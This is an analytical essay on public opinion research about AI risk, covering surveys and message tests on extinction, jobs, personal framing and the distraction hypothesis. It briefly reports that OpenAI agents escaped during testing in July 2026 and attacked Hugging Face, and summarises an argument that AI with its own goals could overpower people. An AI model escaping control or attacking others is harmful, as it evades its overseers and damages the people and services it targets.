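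It is still hard to see why a date of 2060 would frighten people who expected AI to take over human work much earlier. In the Centre for the Governance of AI's survey, the median American saw a 54% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" within 10 years, and 2060 should reassure someone with that view. The simplest explanation for the extra worry is that people had just read about machines replacing nurses and clerks, which would have worried them whatever the date.

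The experiment is stronger evidence against the tactic than against construal level theory. The theory is about how near an event feels, and people who didn't believe the forecast for 2026 had no reason to feel that mass unemployment was near. Menon and Zhang acknowledge that they did not test how credible people found the forecasts.

With extinction, credibility could be a bigger obstacle. About two thirds or more of Americans told Elsey and Moss that extinction from AI within 10 years was not at all likely, so a warning that everyone will be dead by 2035 contradicts what most of its audience believes. Retraining can't protect anyone from extinction, though, and anyone who came to believe in a near date would have far more reason to want the government to act. The events of 2026 may also have made short forecasts easier to believe than they were in March 2024.

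### Looking past the catastrophe

How bad people think extinction would be depends partly on how far into the future they look. Schubert and colleagues studied this with a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. Most ranked them in that order, and those who did then said whether the difference in badness was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

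The first difference is much greater in number of deaths. In a population of eight billion, it amounts to 6.4 billion deaths, compared with a further 1.6 billion for the second. Parfit still thought the second difference was greater, because survivors could rebuild, while extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have come later. Schubert and colleagues describe people who choose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

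The researchers randomly assigned 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States to five versions of the question. No version mentioned AI. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

| Version | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
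| Reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants have a long and wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

The reminder more than doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad, to half of the Britons and four in ten of the Americans. Only the promise of a wonderful future produced a clear majority. Leaving out people who gave an unexpected ranking makes little difference to the comparison, even though the reminder group lost more of them. Among everyone in Britain who saw each version, 19% found extinction uniquely bad with the plain question, 39% with the reminder and 67% with the wonderful future.

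Of the four altered versions, the reminder comes closest to a pure framing effect, since the others change what happens to whom. Participants read that humanity could recover from losing 80% and go on to a long future, but would have no future after extinction. The plain question already implied this. However, the reminder's wording favoured one answer, and some participants may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

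Schubert and colleagues conclude that people neglect the long-term consequences and concentrate on the victims. But someone could think carefully about the long term and still count deaths, if they don't believe that people who never exist have lost anything. In a separate survey, the researchers asked 183 Americans whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to neutral. Still, a reminder shouldn't change the answers of people with a settled view on this, and it raised the share by 27 points in Britain and 21 in the United States. Neglect therefore probably explains a good part of the result when there was no reminder.

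People still cared about extinction, even without the lost future as a reason. In the same survey of 183 Americans, 78% called extinction bad, and the average rating for how strongly humanity needs to prevent it was 6 out of 7.

People who work on or campaign about extinction are more likely to find it uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues also recruited, largely through effective altruism groups, 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. Of those who gave the expected ranking, 86% found extinction uniquely bad when they read the plain question, compared with 37% among Oxford students. A campaigner who says "extinction" may therefore be thinking of thousands of lost generations, while most of the audience is thinking of the people who would die.

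That difference could matter even more for disempowerment, which need not kill anyone. The loss would lie mostly in what humanity could no longer decide or become, and people in these experiments tended to overlook that kind of loss. The sterilisation version comes closest to testing this, because it ends humanity without killing anybody. In that version, twice as many Britons gave the lost future more weight. Among Americans the share rose by only 10 points, which could have been chance.

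## Harm to humanity, to one's children or to oneself

Polls on extinction usually ask about humanity as a whole. Personal framing varies the victim, for instance between humanity, one's children and oneself. A question might ask respondents how AI will affect their own lives, and a message might describe a harm that could happen to them or their families. People tend to express less worry when a question is about their own lives, yet many campaigners believe that personal messages work better. Both could be true, because someone who doubts that AI will harm her may still pay more attention to a story about a person like her.

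### Fear for society and for oneself

In October 2025, Travis M. of Clearer Thinking, an organisation that publishes studies and tools on reasoning, asked 403 Americans how concerned they were about AI's effects on their own lives and on society (*Study Report*). For their own lives, 35% chose one of the two highest answers and 36% chose one of the two lowest. For society, the figures were 55% and 21%. The same people answered both questions. Of them, 43% were more concerned about society, 2.4% were more concerned about their own lives, and the rest gave the same answer to both.

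The gap needn't mean that people are too optimistic about themselves. If AI were going to eliminate one job in five, spread evenly across the workforce, society would be certain to have mass unemployment, but each worker would have a 20% chance of losing her job. She could reasonably be very concerned about society and only somewhat concerned about herself.

Extinction is different, because a 10% chance that AI kills everyone next year is also a 10% chance that it kills the respondent. Someone who mainly feared extinction within her lifetime would have less reason to be calmer about herself than about society, though she might still give society the higher rating because so many more people would die. Many of the 43% were probably thinking of harms that affect only some people, such as job losses and scams.

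Polls about jobs show a similar pattern. In April 2025, a Quinnipiac University poll found that Americans expected AI to cause job losses but that workers didn't think their own jobs would disappear. Both expectations could be correct, since most workers would keep their jobs even if AI eliminated one in five. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how to campaign about AI, cites two other polls from 2025. In a Pew Research Center poll, 32% of workers thought AI would mean fewer job opportunities for them in the long run. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 71% of Americans were concerned that AI would permanently put too many people out of work. The Pew question asked what workers expected and the Reuters/Ipsos question asked what concerned people, so asking about people in general instead of oneself explains only part of the gap.

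### Worry in daily life

Elsey and Moss wanted to know how much people actively worried about AI, as opposed to expressing concern when a pollster raised the subject. In April 2023, they asked Americans how much they worried *in their daily lives* about the negative effects of AI on their life and on society. An estimated 72% worried only a little or not at all, 21% a fair amount, and fewer than 10% a lot or more. In the same month, YouGov found 46% concerned that AI would end humanity. Since the daily-life question covered society as well as the respondent's own life, its low figures show how little people thought about AI from day to day, not how safe they felt personally.

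Daily worry has risen since then. When Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025, 56% worried only a little (37%) or not at all (19%). Most of the increase had happened by the summer of 2024. Over roughly the same period, concern about extinction in YouGov's polls fell by 10 points, so the growing daily worry was probably about something else, such as jobs, schools or fake images. Both trends come from polls taken before the 2026 incidents with AI agents, which may have changed them.

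Rethink Priorities also expresses the rise as a "probability of superiority" of 0.59. This means that if we picked one adult from the 2025 survey and one from April 2023 at random, the adult from 2025 would be the more worried 59% of the time, counting ties as half. Rethink Priorities interprets this as 57–59% of adults worrying more than they would have in 2023 (the lower figure comes from a comparison with June of that year), but that doesn't follow. Suppose we sort people into those who worry at most a little and those who worry more. The shares were 72% and 28% in 2023, and 56% and 44% in 2025, which gives

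0.5 + (0.44 × 0.72 − 0.56 × 0.28) / 2 ≈ 0.58.

That is almost the same number, yet only 16% of people need to have changed their answers to produce it.

### Parents' worries about their children

King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) reports a survey of 2,000 people in the UK in April 2026. Of parents with children under 30, 50% were worried about how AI might affect their child's career and 15% were excited. More mothers (56%) than fathers (43%) were worried.

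The 50% isn't comparable with the 69% of the public who were worried about the economic impact of job losses from AI. Parents had the option of answering that they were neither excited nor worried, and 29% did, but the question about the economy had no such option. The figures therefore don't show that people fear more for the economy than for their own children.

The survey's organisers say that people are particularly worried about young people and entry-level jobs. According to DIGIT, they found somewhat less concern about people's own jobs. This fits the American pattern and suggests that people fear more for the young than for themselves. On job losses, people aged 16 to 29 were as worried about the economic impact as the public as a whole, at 69%. This counts against one reading of *Mass unemployment, civil unrest*, in which Desmarais writes that the public is more concerned about AI's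 impact on young people "than they are". That phrase could also mean that the public worries about the young more than the young do.

Worry about one's children also doesn't seem to lead to much action. Among parents of children aged 11 to 29, 31% had talked to their child about how AI might affect their career, and 16% had discouraged a career or subject because AI might replace it. Some parents may not know what to advise. But if half of parents are worried and most haven't discussed the subject with their child, campaigners can't assume that worried parents will write to a politician about it.

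### AI among other public problems

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that campaigns should start from worries like these instead of extinction. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. Seismic calls itself a non-profit "dedicated to making responsible AI a human priority" in a press release for its *On the Razor's Edge* (2025). Trippenbach and colleagues' paper treats extinction as a real danger, so they had no obvious motive to make warnings about it look weak. But in July 2025, three months before testing which messages worked best, Seismic had already announced that people were ready to mobilise over what AI does to their personal lives, so it would have been awkward to find that extinction messages worked better.

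The July report was based on a June survey of about 2,000 people each in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Yet 57% were concerned about its effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Among parents, 52% were worried about their child becoming friends with an AI and 69% about their child having a romantic relationship with one. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that people see AI as something that makes existing problems worse rather than as a separate problem.

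A later survey in Sweden supports this. Futurion (2026), a think tank that worked with Seismic, reports that Swedes see war and terrorism, and crime and violence, as society's biggest problems and expect AI to make both worse. They are most pessimistic about AI's effects on disinformation and unemployment.

AI may no longer rank so low, though. GZERO Media (2026) reports a June 2026 poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, in which just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. At least some of the change is probably real, but we can't tell how much, because the countries were different and asking about the next five years makes people more likely to choose a problem they expect to grow.

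### The Seismic message test

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans from online panels, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. The messages were about the same length, and the researchers weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 vote.

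They used a method called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each respondent answered 15 questions, and each question showed four of the 18 messages at random. The respondent picked the message that would make her most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative, and the one that would make her least likely to. Everyone therefore saw each message

15 × 4 / 18 ≈ 3.3

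times on average. In the simplest form of scoring, a message gains a point each time somebody picks it as the most persuasive of the four and loses a point each time somebody picks it as the least.

Messages about jobs came first, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk had the lowest score. It came last or second-to-last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

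MaxDiff is good at ranking messages, because people can't call all of them persuasive. But it can't show whether the lowest-ranked message works. Suppose that reading about jobs would get 30% of people to sign a petition, and reading about extinction would get 25%. If asked to choose between the two, most people might pick jobs nearly every time, which would make the extinction message look very ineffective. One message in every set of four must also come last, even for a respondent who would sign after reading any of them. Trippenbach and colleagues therefore go too far when they call existential risk messages "ineffective across all general public demographics". To show that, they would have needed to compare how many people signed something in a group that read only the extinction message and in a group that read nothing.

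The respondents also had to predict what would move them to act, which people are often bad at. In Seismic's focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. This is a serious problem for a campaign on jobs, because people who respond to it by retraining don't put any pressure on the government by doing so.

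With only three messages per theme, one bad message can also lower a theme's average a lot. This happened to mental health, where people disliked the line "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without that line, the theme's average was zero, meaning people picked the other two messages as most persuasive about as often as least persuasive. Extinction might also have ranked higher with better messages, or with the same messages a year later, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

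More importantly, the test didn't isolate the effect of personal framing. That would require describing the same harm with different victims, such as "AI could kill everyone" and "AI could kill your children". The messages on jobs and extinction described different harms, which also differed in when they would happen, how likely they seemed and how often people had heard of them. Any of these differences could explain the result.

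### Why extinction came last

Trippenbach and colleagues give three reasons why people don't respond to warnings of extinction. They take all three from research on other subjects, and acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of them affect how people respond to messages about AI.

One reason is that people avoid thoughts of death. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people anxious, and they defend themselves by dismissing the reminder or clinging to what they already believe. The evidence cited comes from studies of topics such as advertising and conversations with cancer patients. The paper's own results fit the theory poorly, though. When Seismic's focus groups discussed children, participants kept bringing up two teenagers, Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, who killed themselves after talking to chatbots. These are painful reminders of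 death, yet messages about children came second. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also bring death to mind, did better than those on inequality.

Another reason is that people underestimate exponential growth. If something doubles every four months, it doubles nine times in three years and ends up 2⁹ = 512 times as large. Someone who expects it to grow by the same amount every four months would guess 10 times. Experiments since the 1970s have found errors like this, even among well-educated people. Trippenbach and colleagues think this makes scenarios of very fast AI progress feel unrealistic. But the public doesn't seem to expect slow progress. Elsey and Moss estimated in April 2023 that 67% of Americans thought it at least moderately likely that AI would become more intelligent than people. Many respondents to the Centre for the Governance of AI's survey also expected very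 capable AI within ten years. People who already expect very capable AI may still doubt that it would kill anyone, and understanding exponential growth better wouldn't change that.

The last reason is the self-reference effect, which is most relevant to personal framing. In memory experiments, people remember information better when they relate it to themselves. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that nobody has experienced an AI takeover, so people can't relate warnings about one to their own lives, whereas any parent can imagine losing a child. This is plausible, but people who remember a message better don't necessarily act on it. The effect also doesn't explain why inequality and mental health did badly, since many people have been poorer than their neighbours or known someone with depression, while hardly anyone has experienced an attack with weapons of mass destruction.

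The paper's only original data on these mechanisms come from Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low between 2021 and 2025, with a small peak when CAIS published its statement. Searches for "AI suicide" rose sharply in August 2025 after news of Adam Raine's death, and searches for "AI regulation" rose with them. This suggests that one child's death led more people to search for information about regulation than three years of warnings about extinction had. However, a lawsuit over a real death is news, and people search for news stories whether or not they relate them to themselves. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that search data are volatile and don't necessarily predict lasting political activity.

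They also discuss a counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which showed Americans dying in a nuclear war and influenced public opinion. They argue that nuclear war was not abstract in 1983, because people knew about Hiroshima and millions remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. This reasonably defends the self-reference explanation. It also makes the explanation based on avoiding death harder to believe, since those memories should have made the film an even stronger reminder of mortality.

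A simpler explanation than fear of death is that people would rather sign a petition about a problem they expect to have, and they find extinction less likely than job losses. In the King's survey, 57% of the British public thought AI would eliminate far more jobs than it creates. In Elsey and Moss's survey, 22% of Americans thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 50 years. If perceived likelihood is the main reason, campaigners who warn of extinction should spend less effort on making it feel personal and more on explaining why it could happen.

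### Other comparisons of AI's harms

Travis M.'s survey is a useful check because participants rated each harm separately instead of choosing between harms. They rated 16 possible concerns, presented in random order, from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). Misinformation ranked first, followed by scams and the use of AI for authoritarian control. The table compares some of the other ranks with Seismic's results for the closest theme.

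| Concern in the 16-item survey | Rank out of 16, Travis M. | Closest theme and its rank out of 6, Trippenbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Job losses | 4 | Jobs, 1 |
| Autonomous weapons | 6 | Weapons of mass destruction, 3 |
| Handing over more and more control to AI | 7 | None |
| Inequality | 11 | Inequality, 4 or 5 |
| Superintelligence | 13 | Existential risk, 6 |
| Relationships with AI | 15 | Children, 2 |

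Concern about jobs ranked high in both studies, and concern about superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people in all areas, ranked low. But superintelligence still scored above 2, or "somewhat concerned", as did every other harm except the suffering of AI systems. A harm can therefore rank near the bottom and still concern most people who read about it. Many of the confidence intervals overlap, so the exact order in the middle of the list is uncertain.

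The results don't fit the idea that people care most about what is close to home. A scam can happen to anybody, but few Americans in 2025 can have had much personal experience of AI-powered authoritarian control. Relationships with AI, which Seismic considers one of the most promising subjects for campaigns, came second to last. This may be partly because the survey asked about adults' relationships with AI as well as children's, and many people think adults are free to date an AI if they want to.

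Gradual loss of control also ranked six places above superintelligence. It was described as people having less and less say over decisions and the future, which is close to disempowerment. So people who find a takeover by superintelligence far-fetched may still worry about a slow loss of control. The difference in rank might be due to chance, but a message about gradual disempowerment would be worth testing against one about extinction.

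Travis M. also ran a randomised test of detail. Half of the participants read a one-sentence definition of each concern, while the other half also read a longer description with examples. For superintelligence, the longer text ended with the possible end of all life on Earth. Average concern across the 16 items was 0.14 points higher in the group that read more, which was not statistically significant. Travis M. concludes that the extra information "made no difference", but the sample was too small to show this. If individual averages had a standard deviation of around 0.9 points, which is a guess, the margin of error would be

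1.96 × 0.9 × √(1/200 + 1/203) ≈ 0.18,

so the true effect could be anything from slightly below zero to about 0.3 points. An effect of 0.3 would be larger than the difference the study found between women and men.

The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes three surveys of 7,867 American adults in total. The institute, an American organisation that studies how to communicate about social issues, randomly assigned people to read one short message about AI or no message, then measured their views, including their support for policies to prevent harm from AI. This design is better suited to testing messages than Seismic's, which had no comparison group that read nothing. But FrameWorks' messages were about bias in AI systems, not extinction, and it ran the surveys between July 2022 and March 2023, before most of the public debate about AI risk.

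In a FrameWorks pilot study, researchers asked 250 people to define AI, and some described it as a sentient, autonomous being. The researchers then gave them definitions of AI as a process for finding patterns in large amounts of data. The two most effective definitions improved understanding and led people to focus less on AI as conscious. Campaigners against bias may welcome this, since it draws attention to the data. But warnings about loss of control may be harder to imagine coming true for someone who has just read that AI finds patterns, even though a system doesn't need to be conscious to escape human control.

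### Whether to warn of extinction

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the American nonprofit where Eliezer Yudkowsky works, disagrees with Seismic and argues for saying plainly that advanced AI could kill everyone. It wants an international halt to the development of more powerful AI. Worries about jobs or chatbots don't justify such an extraordinary measure, because governments can respond to them with retraining for workers and age limits on chatbots. Campaigners who want a halt because they fear extinction will eventually have to say so, and people they recruited with talk of jobs may feel misled.

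Seismic's approach can be honest, because the everyday harms are real and Trippenbach and colleagues recommend linking them openly to wider rules. They also make a good political argument that industry lobbyists have more influence over an issue when voters don't care much about it, and that years of warnings about extinction had not produced a mass movement by the time they wrote.

But a small movement can matter, and MaxDiff averages would miss the people most likely to join one. Suppose 1% of the public would devote years to preventing extinction, while everyone else would rather sign a petition about jobs. The jobs message would win the test easily, although the 1% might achieve more. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that early warnings of mortal danger moved existing AI safety campaigners to act, and describe them as unusual. Other people can also become more worried when they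 hear the argument at length, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* found at a talk at Harvard.

To find likely supporters, Seismic sorted the respondents to its five-country survey into 20 groups by their answers to 15 questions. It then selected five groups that were more concerned about AI or thought their jobs more exposed to it, and were more inclined to take civic action. It particularly recommends "Tech-Positive Urbanites", who worry mostly about their own jobs, and "World Guardians", who worry about society and already see AI as adding to existential risks, for instance through its use in warfare. The five groups unsurprisingly look easy to mobilise, since Seismic chose them partly for being concerned and active. The message test took place four months after this survey and used different respondents, so it doesn't show which messages these groups prefer.

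The disagreement depends largely on whether support won on jobs or child safety would carry over to rules on catastrophic risk. Trippenbach and colleagues think it could, and compare AI to the environment, where separate campaigns on air quality, wildlife and energy eventually merged into one political cause. They argue that anger over chatbots and suicide could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and legal liability, all of which would also help against larger dangers. They admit that governments might stop at age restrictions.

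Some of these measures would carry over better than others. Auditors with the legal power to inspect a chatbot for harm to teenagers could later inspect AI systems for signs of resisting control, though they would need different tests and skills. Liability would carry over badly, because the threat of a lawsuit can't deter a company from causing a disaster that would leave no one able to sue. A rule requiring tests before release, if it applied only when a product reached customers, would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, because they escaped while OpenAI was still testing them.

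Concern about jobs could lead people to support policies even less related to catastrophic risk. According to Desmarais, 53% of the public in the King's survey wanted retraining programmes and 53% wanted a tax on companies that replace workers with AI. Neither policy would make an AI system easier to control. In the same survey, 66% favoured tighter regulation of AI companies, which could make AI systems easier to control, depending on what the rules covered.

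There is better evidence that people can worry about both everyday harms and severe dangers. In Rethink Priorities' 2025 survey, people who agreed that AI poses severe dangers also tended to agree with statements of concern about bias and privacy. In Travis M.'s survey, too, people who were more concerned about one harm tended to be more concerned about all the others. Rethink Priorities also showed some respondents, chosen at random, a version of its ethics statement that put problems like bias and privacy ahead of more speculative harms. Agreement with that version averaged 1.0 on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with 1.4 for the version that didn't mention speculative harms. The longer statement gave people more to disagree with, which may explain some of the difference, but a campaign on everyday harms would probably gain nothing by belittling the larger ones.

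These correlations don't show that making people more worried about jobs would make them more willing to support rules on catastrophic risk. People who worry about jobs may just be prone to worry in general. To test this, researchers could give a random half of a sample a message about jobs or children, then ask everyone about rules for the most powerful AI systems. The closest evidence is Menon and Zhang's experiment, in which forecasts of automation didn't raise support even for policies on unemployment. Worry about jobs therefore seems unlikely to make people support rules meant to prevent extinction.

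## What reading or hearing about extinction does to opinion

Some critics fear that warnings about extinction draw attention away from problems AI already causes. In 2023 an editorial in the journal *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes, urged people to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Researchers call this worry the distraction hypothesis. If it is right, reading that AI might kill everyone should make people care less about biased software, misinformation and lost jobs.

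Hoes and Gilardi tested the hypothesis in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Three groups each read five headlines with short lead texts. One group read about AI's catastrophic risks to humanity, one about its present harms and one about its benefits. A fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that tone and political slant would not differ between topics.

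The experiments ran in February, May and June 2024, with 3,000, 3,000 and 4,800 members of Prolific. All were American except 1,500 Britons in May, and nobody took part twice.

### Ratings after five headlines

In February, participants rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" various problems. Hoes and Gilardi later decided that this wording mixed up capability and likelihood, since a person can think AI is capable of causing a problem without expecting it to happen. In May, they asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In June, they asked about capability, likelihood and impact. The table shows how the headlines about catastrophe changed the average ratings.

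| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
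| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-values need adjusting because the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none of the effects existed, testing each at the usual 5% level would produce about 3.5 false positives (69 × 0.05).

The warnings raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Six of the seven ratings of present harms also rose, though only one rise was statistically significant after adjustment. Those ratings should have fallen if the warnings had distracted people from present harms.

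The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in May, which is the largest change in the table and only just misses significance. The June experiment did not reproduce it. A rise of 0.11 with an unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a standard error of about 0.15, so the 95% interval runs from

0.11 − 1.96 × 0.15 ≈ −0.18 to 0.11 + 1.96 × 0.15 ≈ 0.40.

That interval is consistent with a small fall in June but not with one of 0.42. The May result may have been chance, or it may have come from something that changed between the experiments. Half of the May sample was British, and each person in May rated only one of the statements about present harms, while people in June rated all of them. Hoes and Gilardi fairly conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction.

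People in every group, including the one that had just read the warnings, also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than catastrophe, and thought present harms more likely. The University of Zurich's press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, presents this as a finding about what alarms people. But the likelihood question covered only ten years, and AI already produces misinformation and biased decisions, so even people who are very frightened of extinction should rate those harms as more likely than the end of humanity.

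Strangely, people thought the impact of a catastrophe for humanity would be about as significant as that of present harms or of AI's benefits. Perhaps they gave nearly everything a high score, or took "significant" to mean little more than "noticeable". Either way, we can't tell from these ratings which problem people would want a government to deal with first.

Rating scales also make distraction hard to detect, because a respondent can give both dangers a ten. The hypothesis is about attention, which is limited. Asking respondents to rank the dangers or divide a budget between them would force a choice. Hoes and Gilardi did ask for rankings in the first two experiments, but they base their conclusion on the ratings.

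### Months of news coverage

Many critics who call talk of extinction a distraction are concerned more with institutions than with individual readers. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks their argument into the claims that such talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while calling for self-regulation, and helps companies turn public discussion towards the future. The paper disputes these claims, arguing for example that a wider range of dangers strengthens the case for regulating AI now. Showing people headlines can't settle the dispute, because voters could remain just as worried about biased software while a parliamentary committee spends its year on superintelligence.

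A 2026 review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, makes the same distinction. It treats the Zurich result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

Even for individuals, the effect of five headlines is a poor guide to the effect of months of coverage. In the experiment, the warnings did not displace other news, since participants would otherwise have read nothing. In a newspaper, a story about extinction may replace one about a welfare algorithm, which the reader then never learns about. Repetition could strengthen the effect of a message or make people tired of it. Readers outside an experiment can also skip the story or read a rebuttal the next day. By 2024, the group that read nothing had already lived through more than a year of news about ChatGPT, so the experiments measured the effect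 of adding five headlines to that coverage.

Surveys that follow the same people over time can come closer to measuring the effect of regular news. In a national panel survey, Brewer and co-authors found that people's use of technology news predicted changes in their support for AI. But people choose their news, so those who followed technology news might have changed their minds anyway.

The Existential Risk Observatory's survey series, which tracks the causes of human extinction that people name unprompted, has a similar weakness. Its *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* tentatively attributes the latest rise in awareness to faster AI progress and a summer of incidents that drew heavy media attention. The series can't separate the effects of the incidents from those of the coverage, or either from the effects of everything else that happened in 2026.

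### An evening at Harvard

An hour of argument might change opinions more than a few headlines do. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares and the host, Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department, surveyed the audience before and after the talk and published the results as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

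Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had gathered beforehand. One was that language models learn from human writing and may therefore be better able to understand what people value. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed both surveys.

The main question was Grace and colleagues' question about future AI advances, from their survey of AI researchers, with an added instruction to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". The answers depend on that assumption, so someone who expects governments to step in could answer 70% and still think the world will probably be fine.

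The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, and the mean from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median looks much more impressive because of how people answered. They chose one of seven ranges: under 5%, 5–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80%, 80–95% or above 95%. The analysis then treated each answer as the midpoint of its range. The median is the answer of the person in the middle, in this case the 45th of 89, so it can only jump from one midpoint to another. Suppose that 44 people had started at 60% or higher and 45 below it. If a single person then moved from "40–60%" to "60–80%", the median would jump by 20 points, while the mean would rise by only

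20 / 89 ≈ 0.2 points.

After the Harvard event, most people (54) chose the same risk range as before, while 29 chose a higher one and 6 chose a lower one. The share who put the risk at 40% or more rose from 57% to 65%, a net gain of about seven people. The mean rose by 6.4 points, which is the better summary of the change.

People who knew less about the subject moved more:

| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
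|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One further person had heard nothing about the subject.) We would expect this pattern if the arguments themselves were persuasive, since people who had already heard them would have taken them into account. The groups began with similar estimates, so the experts' estimates can't have stayed still just because they were already near 100%. Careless answering can't explain why nine of the 15 people who knew a little moved up and none moved down. If each of the nine had been equally likely to move up or down, the chance of all nine moving up would have been 1 in 2⁹, or 1 in 512.

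Two of the ten self-described experts moved down, which could easily be chance. The survey also asked about familiarity only after the event, and someone who had just heard a surprising argument might have decided that they had known less than they thought. That would put people whose minds had changed into the less familiar groups and create some of the gradient by itself.

Kestin and Soares report that the data on all 89 people are 3,734 times as likely under their best-fitting hypothesis as under the assumption that people were equally likely to move up or down. This is strong evidence that the movement was upward, but friendly pressure to agree with the speaker would produce the same ratio as a sound argument. Anonymous voting by phone should have reduced that pressure, though people can still want to please a speaker who will never know how they voted. The audience's confidence in its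 estimates also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had updated their beliefs, but people swayed by a good speaker would also feel more confident.

The study had no control group, such as a group that heard a talk by a critic of Soares. The audience had chosen to attend an event about a book with an alarming title. Their median estimate before the talk was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave when asked the question without the added assumption, and nearly all of them already agreed with the CAIS statement. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if some of them left early because they weren't convinced, the rise among those who stayed overstates the event's effect. Soares was the speaker and co-wrote both the book and the study, so he had an interest in finding that the event worked. The published tables show that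 the change was modest.

### Articles, videos and short arguments

The Existential Risk Observatory had already run a similar test on people who hadn't chosen the subject. According to its *Paper Summary*, the 500 Americans and Dutch people in its first surveys estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, both before and after reading an article or watching a video. The material was real journalism and online video, such as a CNN clip about Stephen Hawking's warning and a Vox article. The mean estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

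That rise of 6.8 points is almost the same as the rise at Harvard, though it started from a much lower estimate. Again there was no control group, and participants who watched a video about extinction between two identical questions could guess what the researchers were looking for. Videos seemed to raise estimates by 4.8 points more than articles did. But each of the ten surveys showed 50 people one set video or article, so the difference could reflect the choice of videos and articles more than the medium.

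In 2024 AI Impacts tested shorter texts, taken from its list *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, in which each argument is a few lines long. One argument is that people will build AI systems with goals of their own, fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and make the systems capable enough to get their way. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, about 570 Americans estimated the probability of extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of the arguments, and estimated the probability again.

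In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average rose by only about 1.3 points. Some of the movement was probably noise. People who answered with a slider changed their answers more often in both directions than people who typed a number, presumably because it is hard to return a slider to exactly the same place. One participant called an argument fairly compelling and cut his estimate from 26% to zero.

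AI Impacts also included a dummy argument that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It was the third-worst of the eleven arguments at raising estimates, but people rated it the third most compelling. They may have meant that it was a good argument about music. With only about 45 people per argument, the ranking of the real arguments isn't reliable either, so it's a poor basis for choosing a campaign message.

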